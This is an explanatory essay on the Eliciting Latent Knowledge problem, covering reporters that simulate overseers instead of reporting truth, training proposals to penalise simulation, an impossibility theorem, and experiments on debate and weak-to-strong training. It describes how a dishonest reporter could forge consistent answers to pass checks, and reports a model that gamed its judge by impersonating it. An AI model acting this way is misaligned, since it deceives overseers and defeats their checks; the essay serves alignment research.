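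It matters only under a demanding condition, because training does not have to select the simulator of the limit. As with H(8) in the earlier example, training could instead select a simulator that uses less compute and models a less capable overseer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that simulating the overseer at stage n takes 0.01 × 2ⁿ passes and translation takes 0.5.

| Overseer | Cost of simulation in passes |
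|---|---|
| Stage 5 | 0.32 |
| Stage 6 | 0.64 |
| Stage 20 | about 10,500 |

If the overseer at stage 5 agrees with every training label, training favors the simulator of that overseer over the translator, however much computation it would take to simulate stage 20. If the labels include enough cases that only overseers from stage 6 onwards get right, every simulator in the table that matches them needs more computation than the translator. The builder could also win if stage 5 already detected all tampering, because the stage 5 simulator would then be safe.

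The table leaves out learned shortcuts, which could predict the stage 6 verdicts with much less compute than 0.64 passes. A complete argument would have to establish the minimum compute needed by every reporter that matches the labels but goes wrong in deployment, including reporters nobody has thought of. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues can't supply this minimum because they don't account for compute. Timing one simulator gives only an upper limit on the compute that simulation needs. ARC's counterexample rests on assumptions about how compute requirements grow, and nobody has measured those requirements for an overseer with AI help.

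## Training methods meant to make simulation expensive

Developers can try to make simulation require more computation by changing how they train the reporter. The Alignment Research Center told entrants to its contest that better data alone would probably not solve the problem. It thought the most likely exception was a way to make the loss computationally hard to game, perhaps by having AI help calculate it. Several proposals try something like this, and developers could combine any of them with AI-assisted labelling.

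### Cases that are hard to infer

An operator who makes a plan knows what it does, while a simulator has to infer this from the video and the actions. Developers could make the simulator's task harder by asking operators and their AI assistants to devise thefts that the operator can easily label but that take a lot of computation to infer.

A good hard case gives a simulator no sign that part of its guess is right. Suppose the overseer knows of 100 vulnerabilities and an attack uses a sequence of four, with repeats allowed, so there are 100 million possible sequences. If nothing looks unusual until the simulator has guessed all four, it may have to try a large share of them. But if it can check each step separately, it has to try at most 100 vulnerabilities per step, or 400 altogether.

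The operators need cases that are hard for the simulator but not for the predictor, and they can't see directly what the predictor has worked out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no good way to produce such cases. In its counterexample, ARC assumes that the people questioning the reporter will not think of any, but it allows that somebody designing the training method might find a way to generate them.

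### Consistency checks

A simulator works out a convincing answer to each question separately, so its answers to many questions may be inconsistent. For example, a human might compare two plans with nearly identical actions and videos. Both plans involve tampering, but a loose cable reveals it in only one video. If the reporter mentions tampering only when the cable is visible, it may well be simulating a human.

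To turn this into a penalty, developers would run the predictor on many inputs and record how often the reporter gives each combination of answers. A human would judge how plausible the pattern is, and an implausible pattern would increase the loss. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a suspicious pattern. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time.

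For plans that repeatedly access a certain location in memory, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance, because it has learned that this access can corrupt nearby memory. The human notices the access but doesn't understand it, and still gives tampering a 1% chance. Both give stopping the robber a 1% chance. The predictor therefore gives about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while the human would give only 2%.

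Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator assigns equal probability to two explanations. Either one makes the other unnecessary, so the simulator almost never reports both.

| Reporter | Reports tampering | Reports a safe diamond | Reports both | Expected for both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

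The 0.5% that Christiano and colleagues give for the simulator reporting both is a share of only the cases where the diamond looks safe, which are half of the total. Developers could penalise the simulator's strong negative correlation, which comes from the way humans explain what they see.

The penalty could also apply to an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues say that if the diamond looks safe more often than the human expects, the simulator will always show a stronger negative correlation than the translator. A reader questioned this claim in the discussion of the contest. It can't be true in general, because if the vault always did exactly one of the two things, each half the time, the translator would show a correlation of −1 and the simulator about −0.99.

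The hope that such checks could make simulation computationally demanding comes partly from complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover. A single dishonest prover can work out the most convincing reply using a polynomial amount of memory. Two provers who cannot confer have a harder task, because neither sees what the verifier has asked the other. They need a single set of answers that stays convincing under every combination of questions, and in general they can't find one even in exponential time. Police rely on the same difficulty when they question suspects in separate rooms. The reporter similarly answers about one input without access to the others the developers will compare it with. With enough possible comparisons, answering truthfully might take less computation than keeping false answers consistent.

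The verifier in a formal proof uses tests that no false story can reliably pass, but a human's sense of what is plausible offers no such guarantee. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story will always pass the human's checks. Otherwise the checks alone could establish the truth, whereas people usually also need to prefer simple explanations to choose between consistent stories.

A reporter could construct such a story by starting with the human simulator's answers, looking for a correlation that the developers would find suspicious, and changing its answers to remove that correlation without contradicting the video. In the memory example, it might report tampering in 29% of cases, a safe diamond in 29%, and both in 8.6%. These answers look independent and still explain why the diamond looks safe half the time, but the diamond is safe in only 1% of cases.

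To make this adjustment, the reporter has to identify where the human's expectations are wrong. It could do this by running the predictor many times, which would be slow, or by using the intermediate model described earlier, which is only twice the size of the human's model and adds very little computation.

One reader objected that such a small model would not understand the most advanced tricks, so the cheating reporter would fail the checks on plans that used them and score worse than the translator. The reply in the discussion was that the most suspicious correlations probably come from the human's biggest errors, most of which even a slightly better model could correct. The cheating reporter also doesn't have to pass every check. If translation takes half a pass of the predictor and λ is 0.1, the cheating reporter has the lower total loss as long as its extra penalty for inconsistency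 stays below about 0.05.

Developers could rank consistency above speed, so that computing faster would not make up for a failed check. But the translator may fail some checks too, because humans are wrong about some of the correlations they expect. Much seems to depend on whether a slightly larger model would correct most of the human's serious errors or only a few. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some check might still give translation a large advantage.

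Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a vaguer idea, examining why a reporter passes the checks. Suppose it consistently reports that a diamond in the room at minute 10 is likely to be there at minute 11. For a direct translator, the explanation might be a strong connection between two neurons in the predictor. For a simulator, it would be the reporter's own search for a story that a human would accept. A more sophisticated simulator might pass more checks, but the explanation would then include that sophistication. Christiano and colleagues could not say precisely what counts as a reason, so nobody could turn the idea into a training method in that form.

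### Penalties for reading late steps

The predictor probably computes that a theft will happen before it computes the final picture. A translator can use the earlier result, but a simulator needs the final picture because its answers depend on what the human will see. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation the predictor needs to produce the values that the reporter reads. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself.

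Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. The screen later rips. Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order, with the theft at minute 10 and the rip at minute 50 (these times are invented). The translator can answer once the predictor has reached minute 10. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has reached minute 50, when the rip shows that a human will notice, so it requires five times as much of the predictor's work.

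The advantage reverses if, at minute 5, a more careful robber makes the camera show a safe diamond permanently and leaves no clue that a human could find. The theft may or may not happen at minute 40, so what the human will believe is settled 35 minutes before the diamond's fate. The penalty then favours a reporter that stops as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will think so.

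This shortcut does no harm in training, where the labels are correct and the overseer's belief always matches the truth. After deployment, the reporter would answer "safe" as soon as the tampering had succeeded. With AI assistance, the overseer would consider more evidence, which might delay the point at which their belief is settled, but an attack that defeats every later check settles it immediately.

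Some contest entrants proposed limiting the number of internal values the reporter can read. The Alignment Research Center replied that if the reporter chooses which values to read, much the same shortcut works, because predicting what a human will believe may take fewer values than determining what is true. If developers choose the values in advance, they may leave out ones the translator needs. For example, a predictor might keep a list of claims about the world, and where it stores the diamond's location could depend on what else it detected first.

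### Information the reporter does not have

Simulating the labellers should also be harder for a reporter that lacks the information they had. One reader suggested attaching the reporter to a weak predictor trained on low-resolution footage of part of the room, while giving the labellers sharp footage of the whole room and help from a stronger predictor. Others proposed hiding random parts of the reporter's input, so that it couldn't infer whether the labellers had found a clue.

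The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator can make good guesses about what it cannot see. Suppose the human's model gives an 80% chance, based on the blurry footage, that the sharp footage shows an empty pedestal. The simulator then gives "gone" a probability of 80%. Developers include only cases that the labellers felt sure about, so the simulator can improve its estimate by taking into account that the case is in the training set. Guessing at hidden evidence may take more computation than simulating a labeller whose evidence is known, but a predictor that works from the same incomplete input faces a similar difficulty.

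The translator still has an advantage if the predictor has learned more from the blurry footage than the human's model can infer from it. If the diamond is gone and the translator gives that a 99% probability, its loss is 0.01, while the simulator's is 0.22. Such cases might be fairly common, because a second camera can show people that the diamond is gone even if they have no idea how, so assistants would not have to discover and explain the effect first. But training might instead produce a reporter that predicts what the sharp footage would show, and this reporter would miss any theft that fooled both cameras.

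A related proposal gives many reporters different random subsets of the predictor's internal values, in the hope that some subsets are enough for translation but not for simulation. This may fail if simulation needs far fewer values than translation. Suppose each value has a one-half chance of being in a given subset, and a simulator can work from any of 200 separate groups of five values. Fewer than 1 in 500 subsets would lack a complete group, so nearly every reporter could still simulate the human.

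### The mini-model proposal

Another suggestion in the contest discussion was to have the large model build a "mini-model", a small AI that does the same prediction and reporting tasks. The large model could modify the mini-model in each round of training, and its own loss would depend partly on how well the previous version performed. Developers would keep the mini-model small enough to be confident that it was much less intelligent than the overseer with AI help.

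The idea is that a simulator would build a small simulator, which would perform badly because a small model can't easily imitate the reasoning of a much larger one. A translator would only have to compress what it already does. AI assistance might increase the difference between the two, since the small simulator would have to imitate a group of humans and AI assistants.

The person who proposed this admitted that imitating the human might not be very hard, and ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered the idea. The most serious difficulty seems to be the learned shortcuts described earlier, which might let even a mini-model predict most of the overseer's verdicts.

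The large model might also simulate the overseer while building a mini-model that works differently. The proposal relies on this taking more computation than translation, because the translator needs only one method. But if simulation saves more computation than the second method requires, training could still favour simulation.

### A reporter that contains a translator

Even if none of these methods gives an honest reporter the lowest loss, some might achieve ARC's weaker goal, which is for the reporter with the lowest loss to at least contain a direct translator. One example is the reporter that stops early in the case of the careful robber, which has to predict both whether the diamond will really be safe and whether a human will think so. If developers could remove the rule for predicting what a human will think, they would have an honest reporter.

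Developers need to know what a shortcut is to remove it, and they generally won't, because the useful shortcuts probably depend on the predictor, the human's model and the data. If they did know all the useful shortcuts in advance, they could supply them during training and search only for the missing part. A translator would then give the best score, and developers could use it afterwards without the shortcuts.

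Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization here. A human with AI help would try to get the best possible score on the training task, including the penalties for computation, while a search looked for information that helped them. This information might include a translator along with various shortcuts. Developers would then ask the same human to use that information to give good answers instead of high-scoring ones. The search would have to find tricks at least as well as ordinary gradient descent does and express them in a form people can use, which may take more computation. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better regularizers could force a typical bad reporter to rely on a translator.

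### ARC's practical advice

Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they got a powerful AI with very little time to prepare. They would use debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling to improve the labellers' understanding as much as possible, and have skilled people devise tricky inputs and consistency checks. They think this combination may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

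They would also train many reporters with different regularizers, architectures and data. Some reporters would learn from especially careful labels, and others from cases chosen to be as hard as possible for a simulator. Where they could, they would keep some of this data out of the predictor's training, so that the predictor would learn less about what the labellers can detect.

A report of tampering from any one of these reporters would be enough to treat the plan as a problem. A faulty reporter will most likely give the answer a human would have given, so an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves attention even if every other reporter gives a different one. Some contest entrants suggested the opposite, selecting reporters that agree with the rest of the group. The Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if the group already contains direct translators, and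 that it may favor simulators over translators if training already tends to produce simulators.

If each of ten reporters independently has a 20% chance of being a translator, there is an 89% chance that at least one is. In practice, reporters trained on similar data may share the same flaw, which is a good reason to vary their training as much as possible. False alarms also add up. If each of the ten independently objects to 1% of good plans, together they reject almost 10%, though this loss is acceptable when the vault has many good plans to choose from. The rule fails if developers reward a reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others, because its warnings are then weak evidence of tampering.

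With more time, Christiano and colleagues would test each method by training reporters on weaker data and evaluating them against overseers' judgments held back from training. They think the methods combined could plausibly work for predictors that resemble ARC's Bayes net, but would almost certainly fail for large enough models that contain learned optimizers, which are parts that do their own learning or planning to make predictions.

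## Whether unlimited help or perfect labels would be enough

The counterexample to AI-assisted labelling depends on limited computation, because the assistants run out before they have taught the overseer everything the predictor knows. During ARC's 2022 contest, a reader asked whether ARC therefore considered the problem solved if computation were unlimited. The reader called this version "ELK-unlimited" and suspected it was still open, since most of the counterexamples that came to mind had little to do with such limits.

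The person who replied guessed that helping humans understand more would fail even then, at least without a lot more work. They said the failures were less obvious and the counterexamples stranger, and gave three reasons for doubt.

### Help without a budget

One reason is that training data are finite even when help is unlimited, and nobody has a scheme for collecting them. Suppose an overseer with unlimited help can recognise every possible theft, and developers train the reporter on a million of that overseer's labels. If some kind of tampering never appears among the million cases, a reporter that simulates a less capable overseer can match every label and still miss that tampering.

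The result may be an inner alignment problem, in which a model does well in training but has learned a goal its developers didn't intend. Researchers sometimes set such problems aside by assuming that the stakes are low, so that no single mistake does much harm and developers can correct the model as mistakes appear. The person who replied didn't think this assumption would help here, probably because an overseer who needs a vast amount of computation for each label can't keep checking a system in use.

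If the budget were literally unlimited, though, the developers wouldn't need a reporter, because they could ask the overseer about every plan the vault evaluates. The only question would be whether the overseer's answers were right.

The next doubt concerns HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In this thought experiment, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. It is roughly the ideal that iterated amplification tries to approximate. If each person consults ten copies and the chain is six levels deep, more than 1.1 million people work on the question. But it isn't clear that they would ever work out all the science, however long they had. Some discoveries might depend on an intuition that one person builds up over years and can't put into a short answer for someone else.

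Guaranteeing that the group eventually figures everything out would nearly solve ELK. Without that guarantee, the strategy partly leaves the problem to the humans and their assistants. The person who replied also doubted that ELK is a natural part of the unlimited problem to study separately, because anyone relying on scaled-up human deliberation probably has to solve the whole problem along the way.

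The last doubt is that goal-directed processes inside the model may overtake the humans even if the humans deliberate well. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that has a "cognitive scratchspace", like pen and paper, and uses a model of its own to decide what to work out there. A powerful enough predictor could probably tell whether an input could have appeared in training. If it reasons about how to get a low loss, it has no reason to answer well on inputs that could not have appeared in training, however good the labels were.

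The person who replied didn't know how to deal with such processes without requiring the method to be competitive, though a weaker requirement might be enough. So besides keeping a safe system practical to build, the budget requires the overseers to keep up with the system they are supposed to understand. If they need a thousand years to catch up with a model that took a month to train, a goal-directed process could act unnoticed for a long time.

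A related difficulty arises when the predictor itself trains models, such as a small special-purpose model of how objects in the vault collide, because those models could have latent knowledge too. The reporter would then have to solve a small version of ELK each time it answered a question. Christiano and colleagues worry that it would instead learn to train an inner reporter that answers as a human would, since this also gives a low loss. They have very little idea how hard this case is. It might be straightforward once somebody can correctly match the predictor's concepts to the human's, or it might account for most of the difficulty.

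None of these doubts is a worked-out counterexample like the one about gradient descent and science. The person who replied called them a bit of a mess and wanted clearer ones.

### Predicting what humans would predict

Another reader asked for any strategy that ARC believed would solve ELK, even if it made the AI unacceptably less capable. The suggestion in reply was to train the AI to predict what humans would predict rather than what will really happen. Developers could still use science and debate to improve the human predictions.

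In the earlier example, 20 of the vault's million plans lead to a video of a safe diamond, and ten of those are thefts that nobody would notice. Suppose all ten thefts rely on a way of freezing the camera picture that the assisted humans don't know about. The humans would expect the camera to show an empty pedestal, so a search based on their predictions would reject all ten. But if six of the ten good plans also rely on effects the humans don't know about, the humans would expect those six to fail too. The search would then find only four good plans, and none of them would work against a robber whom only the six rejected plans can stop.

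This system can do only what humans with AI help can foresee. The person who suggested it knew of no way to go beyond that, even a very expensive one, and thought that a very expensive solution would probably be close to a full one. If budget were the main obstacle, an expensive solution should be fairly easy to describe, so not knowing of one is some evidence that the main obstacle is something else.

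### Extrapolating from a series of overseers

Developers who can't produce a perfect overseer might instead train on labels from a series of improving ones, H(1) to H(N). But as the Alignment Research Center objected, the reporter may then learn to simulate some later overseer, H(M), instead of reporting the truth.

For example, suppose we number the possible attacks by difficulty, and H(n) recognises every attack up to number n. If the developers stop at H(10) and use only labels they trust, the training data contain attacks 1 to 10. A direct translator gets all of them right, but so do simulators of H(10), H(50) and H(100). Of these, only the translator answers "gone" on attack 120.

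Training could go past H(10) and still produce an AI that simulates an overseer instead of reporting what it knows. A better overseer can be simpler to describe, just as a physicist who knows one general law may be easier to describe than an apprentice who knows 50 special cases. If H(50) has such a law and H(10) does not, a penalty on complexity could favour simulating H(50). It would also favour H(50) over the translator if translation is more complicated still.

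One reader proposed a harsher version, hoping that the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone. The developers would start with an evaluator who is easy to fool, punish the reporter severely for any deception, and then repeat this with slightly stronger evaluators, up to an ordinary human, H(100). A reporter that copied the most recent evaluator would get caught at each new stage. But one that worked out that the series led to H(100) could give H(100)'s answers from the start and never get caught, because the developers have no labels from any evaluator stronger than H(100).

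The reader asked how the reporter could know H(100)'s model of the world after seeing labels from only the first ten evaluators. The objection is reasonable, because those labels don't contain that knowledge. The reporter would have to get it elsewhere, perhaps from what the predictor has learned about people. Someone in the discussion replied that a worst-case counterexample only needs a procedure that fits all the data. They allowed that the method might produce honesty in practice, but were somewhat sceptical.

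Tagging each label with its stage number, as described earlier, penalises a reporter that always simulates H(50), but it also penalises the direct translator. If H(2) labelled a theft "safe", training rewards the answer "safe" for that case with the tag 2, but the translator answers "gone".

The other problem with tags was that a reporter asked for the verdict of stage 1,000 may treat the number as a typing error. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody types 1,000 by mistake, and a one-in-a-billion chance that an overseer at stage 1,000 really labelled the case. A typing error is then 1,000 times more likely, so the reporter would give the verdict of one of the ordinary overseers. The Alignment Research Center doesn't rule out that a reporter might extrapolate better if it treated the stage number as a simple measure of understanding.

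### Errors in the labels

The overseers in these examples make mistakes only where the developers expect them. Real labels will also contain unexpected mistakes, and any systematic error favours the simulator, which can copy it. Random errors, such as a labeller pressing the wrong button, do much less harm because neither reporter can predict them.

Friedl and colleagues define a learnable mistake as a case where an agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict should differ from its best guess about the truth. Whether errors meet this definition can depend on how often the evaluator makes them. Suppose the evaluator wrongly says "safe" in 40% of cases of one type of theft, and nobody can predict which ones. The most likely verdict in each case is still "gone", so a reporter that predicts the verdict and a reporter that tells the truth would both give that answer, and there is no learnable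 mistake under this definition.

A loss based on probabilities penalizes a confident translator more heavily. The simulator can give "gone" a probability of 60%, for an average loss of 0.67, while a translator that is 99% sure of the theft has an average loss of 1.85.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat labelling errors as a secondary problem. Perfect labels wouldn't rule out the simulator, and a training method that favoured the translator when labels were perfect would also work despite some errors. For instance, suppose λ, the strength of the penalty on computation, is 0.01, and the simulator needs 0.46 more passes of the predictor per question than the translator. The penalty then adds 0.0046 more per question to the simulator's loss than to the translator's. Each labelling error that the simulator copies adds about 4.6 more to the translator's loss than to the simulator's,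 so the translator has the lower total loss as long as fewer than about one label in 1,000 contains such an error.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within this margin. Developers could use a loss that compares each answer with an alternative and penalises it only if a human finds it unambiguously worse. A translator would then not be penalised for describing the diamond's position in unusual words, whereas exact imitation would reward a simulator for copying the labeller's wording. But many wrong answers are not unambiguously worse. If the diamond stays in the room, it is hard to say that a forecast giving this a 10% chance was clearly worse than one giving it 90%. They think developers can deal with this by having the predictor generate specific possible outcomes, so that the reporter answers questions about one outcome at a time.

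The developers could also train an AI critic to show how a human's answer might be wrong, for example by pointing out that the shadow under the diamond has not moved for an hour. The human can then decline to label the case without working out what happened. Only confident mistakes do damage, so the critic can make people unsure about many cases, provided enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues mention an error rate of one in a billion, or whatever the margin requires, and don't find that level of confidence extraordinary when somebody is highlighting possible mistakes.

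To see how critics might eliminate label errors, suppose 100 of a million labels are wrong. Each critic exposes 99% of the errors that reach it, but also makes the human discard half of the correct labels.

| Critics used in turn | Labels left | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | about 500,000 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 2 | about 250,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 25 million |
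| 3 | about 125,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 1.25 billion |

These invented figures assume that the critics miss different errors. If all three miss the same ones, the second and third add little. Discarding labels also loses more than the table shows, because people are most likely to have doubts about the difficult thefts, which are the cases that distinguish a translator from a weak simulator. A set of labels with almost no errors might contain only easy cases, which the translator and the simulator both get right.

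Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict what will happen, what a human will judge and what is true. But an AI that knows the truth won't necessarily report it, so the developers would have to reward critics for objections that humans find convincing. This may work when the objection is about a shadow that doesn't move, but it is less likely to work when the objection is about a camera fault that depends on thousands of electrical signals.

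One further suggestion is to train the translator with fewer examples. If 10,000 were enough, the developers could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. However, the translator may need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complicated compared with the predictor. Some ways of learning faster, such as letting the reporter share the predictor's parameters, might also help it to imitate humans. Another suggestion is to look for the few examples that push training towards the simulator. The developers would take questions on which the two reporters disagree, measure how strongly each training example affects the answers, and relabel or remove the most influential examples.

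### When every label is correct

Even if all this worked perfectly, Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem would still apply. They state it using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the resulting score. An arrow from a node into a decision means the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but it is latent for both the AI and the developers because neither observes it. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score, because developers can't base feedback directly on something they haven't observed.

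The environment may also change. For instance, a wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues represent such a change by replacing the probabilities at one or more nodes. They treat an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every possible change. An agent is robustly capable on a set of environments if its policy for each one gets the best possible expected score there.

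An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o)

where o is what the agent observes and P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. If the weather AI gives sun a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%, its honest answer is "sunny", even if the day was in fact foggy. For the vault, this definition is rather weak. An agent that gave the diamond a 51% chance of being safe would be honest if it answered "safe", though the owner would certainly want to know about the other 49%.

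Correct feedback rewards honesty during training, since an agent that earns a point for each true answer does best by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are always true if its observations determine the right answer. As the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score narrows, the errors in its model shrink in proportion, and eventually it considers the true answer the most likely.

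The trouble comes from environments outside training. The proof of the impossibility theorem compares two goals, giving the most likely true answer and giving the evaluator's answer, and goes roughly like this:

1. In every training environment, the evaluator's answer is correct, so the two goals recommend the same answers.
2. In at least one environment outside training, the evaluator makes a mistake that the agent could predict, and the goals recommend different answers.
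3. Some possible agent pursues the evaluator's answer in every environment. By step 1, it gets the best possible score throughout training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that get the best possible score, so it may produce this one.
5. In the environment from step 2, this agent gives the evaluator's mistaken answer although its own model implies a different one, so it is dishonest.

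Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. They apply this conclusion both to systems that only answer questions and to systems that act in the world.

Besides the shared variables, the proof assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes and that every question is unambiguous. Some of the other results need further assumptions. For example, the theorem about learnable mistakes, unlike the impossibility theorem, assumes that an answer affects nothing except the score. That is reasonable for recorded footage but not for a vault whose owner cancels a plan when the reporter answers "gone".

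The theorem's most important condition is the indifference in step 4. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. Given this definition, the conclusion follows almost immediately once the simulator qualifies as optimal in training. The theorem doesn't rule out a learning algorithm that scores only the answers but still reliably finds translators, so the summary about feedback on behaviour is broader than the theorem.

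It also doesn't rule out feedback that depends on how an agent reaches its answers. If developers could recognise when an agent uses the predictor's record of where the diamond is, they could reward it for doing so, and the translator and the simulator would no longer get the same score. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback but don't propose a specific method.

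The only remaining way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to have an evaluator who makes no predictable mistakes in any environment, and unlimited help probably can't provide one. The theorem covers every possible change to the environment, including one that makes all the vault's sensors record the same thing whether or not the diamond is there. The proof needs only one environment where the evaluator makes such a mistake, however unlikely that environment is.

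## Experiments on models trained on an overseer's judgments

The impossibility theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but finding out how often it does takes experiments. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the full strategy, in which a reporter is trained on labels from people who have AI help and then answers questions those people could not have answered. Researchers have tested several parts of the strategy separately, including whether AI help makes people's judgments more accurate.

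### Accuracy with AI help

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews work up to 2024, in which debate helped when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see, but helped less when the judge could read everything. AI-written critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

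Carro and colleagues have since tested debate on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, so each figure comes from roughly a hundred people.

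This supports ARC's advice to use debate, but labels with this many errors would be useless for training a reporter. In the earlier example, the direct translator could tolerate about one copied error per 1,000 labels. Carro and colleagues tried keeping only judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. That left 27.6% of the judgments, and a quarter of those were still wrong. ARC's operators should do much better than strangers reading a short debate, because they stage the thefts themselves.

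AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for these differences. They had stronger models propose solutions to programming and logic problems, added a critic, and asked weaker models whether each solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but plausibly a critic helps only if it knows more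 than the judge and the judge still checks its claims.

People often accept an AI's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's suggestions on 122 difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but did not improve significantly where it was wrong. In those cases, 61% of people adopted the wrong suggestion. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same problem in 35,613 judgments from 416 people. With the kinds of help tested in that study, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy went up.

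Assistance can therefore reduce the number of wrong labels while making the remaining errors more systematic, because many labellers repeat the same assistant's mistake. Systematic errors favour the simulator, and a developer who measured only average accuracy would not notice that the errors had become more systematic.

### Which errors a strong model copies

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model using only the predictions of a GPT-2-level model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the stronger model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. The stronger model did better than the labels it was trained on. This is called weak-to-strong generalization, and it is encouraging for training models on flawed judgments.

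The student did copy some of the errors, though. Harris and colleagues point out that Burns and colleagues got better results when they first trained the strong model further on the subject without labels. This fits the idea that a model corrects its supervisor when it can already use the right concept more easily than it can copy the supervisor's mistakes.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors get through in a simple case. The student is linear, and we measure error by its average square. If the student can represent only some patterns, and fits the labels as closely as those patterns allow, then

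student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error, and it beats the supervisor if the filtered part is larger than A. Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors have the same average error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind that the student can represent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion for another linear model, in which the student copies the teacher's errors in full for the patterns it has learned and strongly reduces them elsewhere.

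Real reporters aren't linear, so this is only suggestive, but it points to a problem for ARC's strategy. A small language model's mistakes may look like noise to a large one, but an overseer's mistakes probably won't look like noise to a predictor that models people well, because it can represent what a person would conclude from the video. Success at filtering out GPT-2's errors might therefore be only weak evidence that we can filter out those of a human with AI help.

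Developers also cannot find out whether a student does better or worse than its supervisor by collecting more cases without reliable labels. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the supervisors make identical predictions on every case and only the truth differs. A given supervisor's student does worse than the supervisor in one world and better in the other. A fairly small number of correct labels can be enough to tell the worlds apart, but developers have none for the thefts that worry ARC.

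Systematic errors have also caused problems in weak-to-strong training. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors who rely on misleading cues, such as a feature linked to a demographic group, and proposes a remedy for when the student fails as a result. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several weak supervisors into a stronger one and trained students that did better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Combining overseers would probably help less if they all had the same AI assistants.

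### A weak judge with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to weak-to-strong training with an assisted supervisor. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using scores from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the trained model soon overtook it. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the trained model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge agreed.

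Without the critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
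| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its highest level as training continued. This matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by not letting it reason before it answered. The critic still helped, and letting the model reply to the critic helped further.

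When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. They solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. With the weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed.

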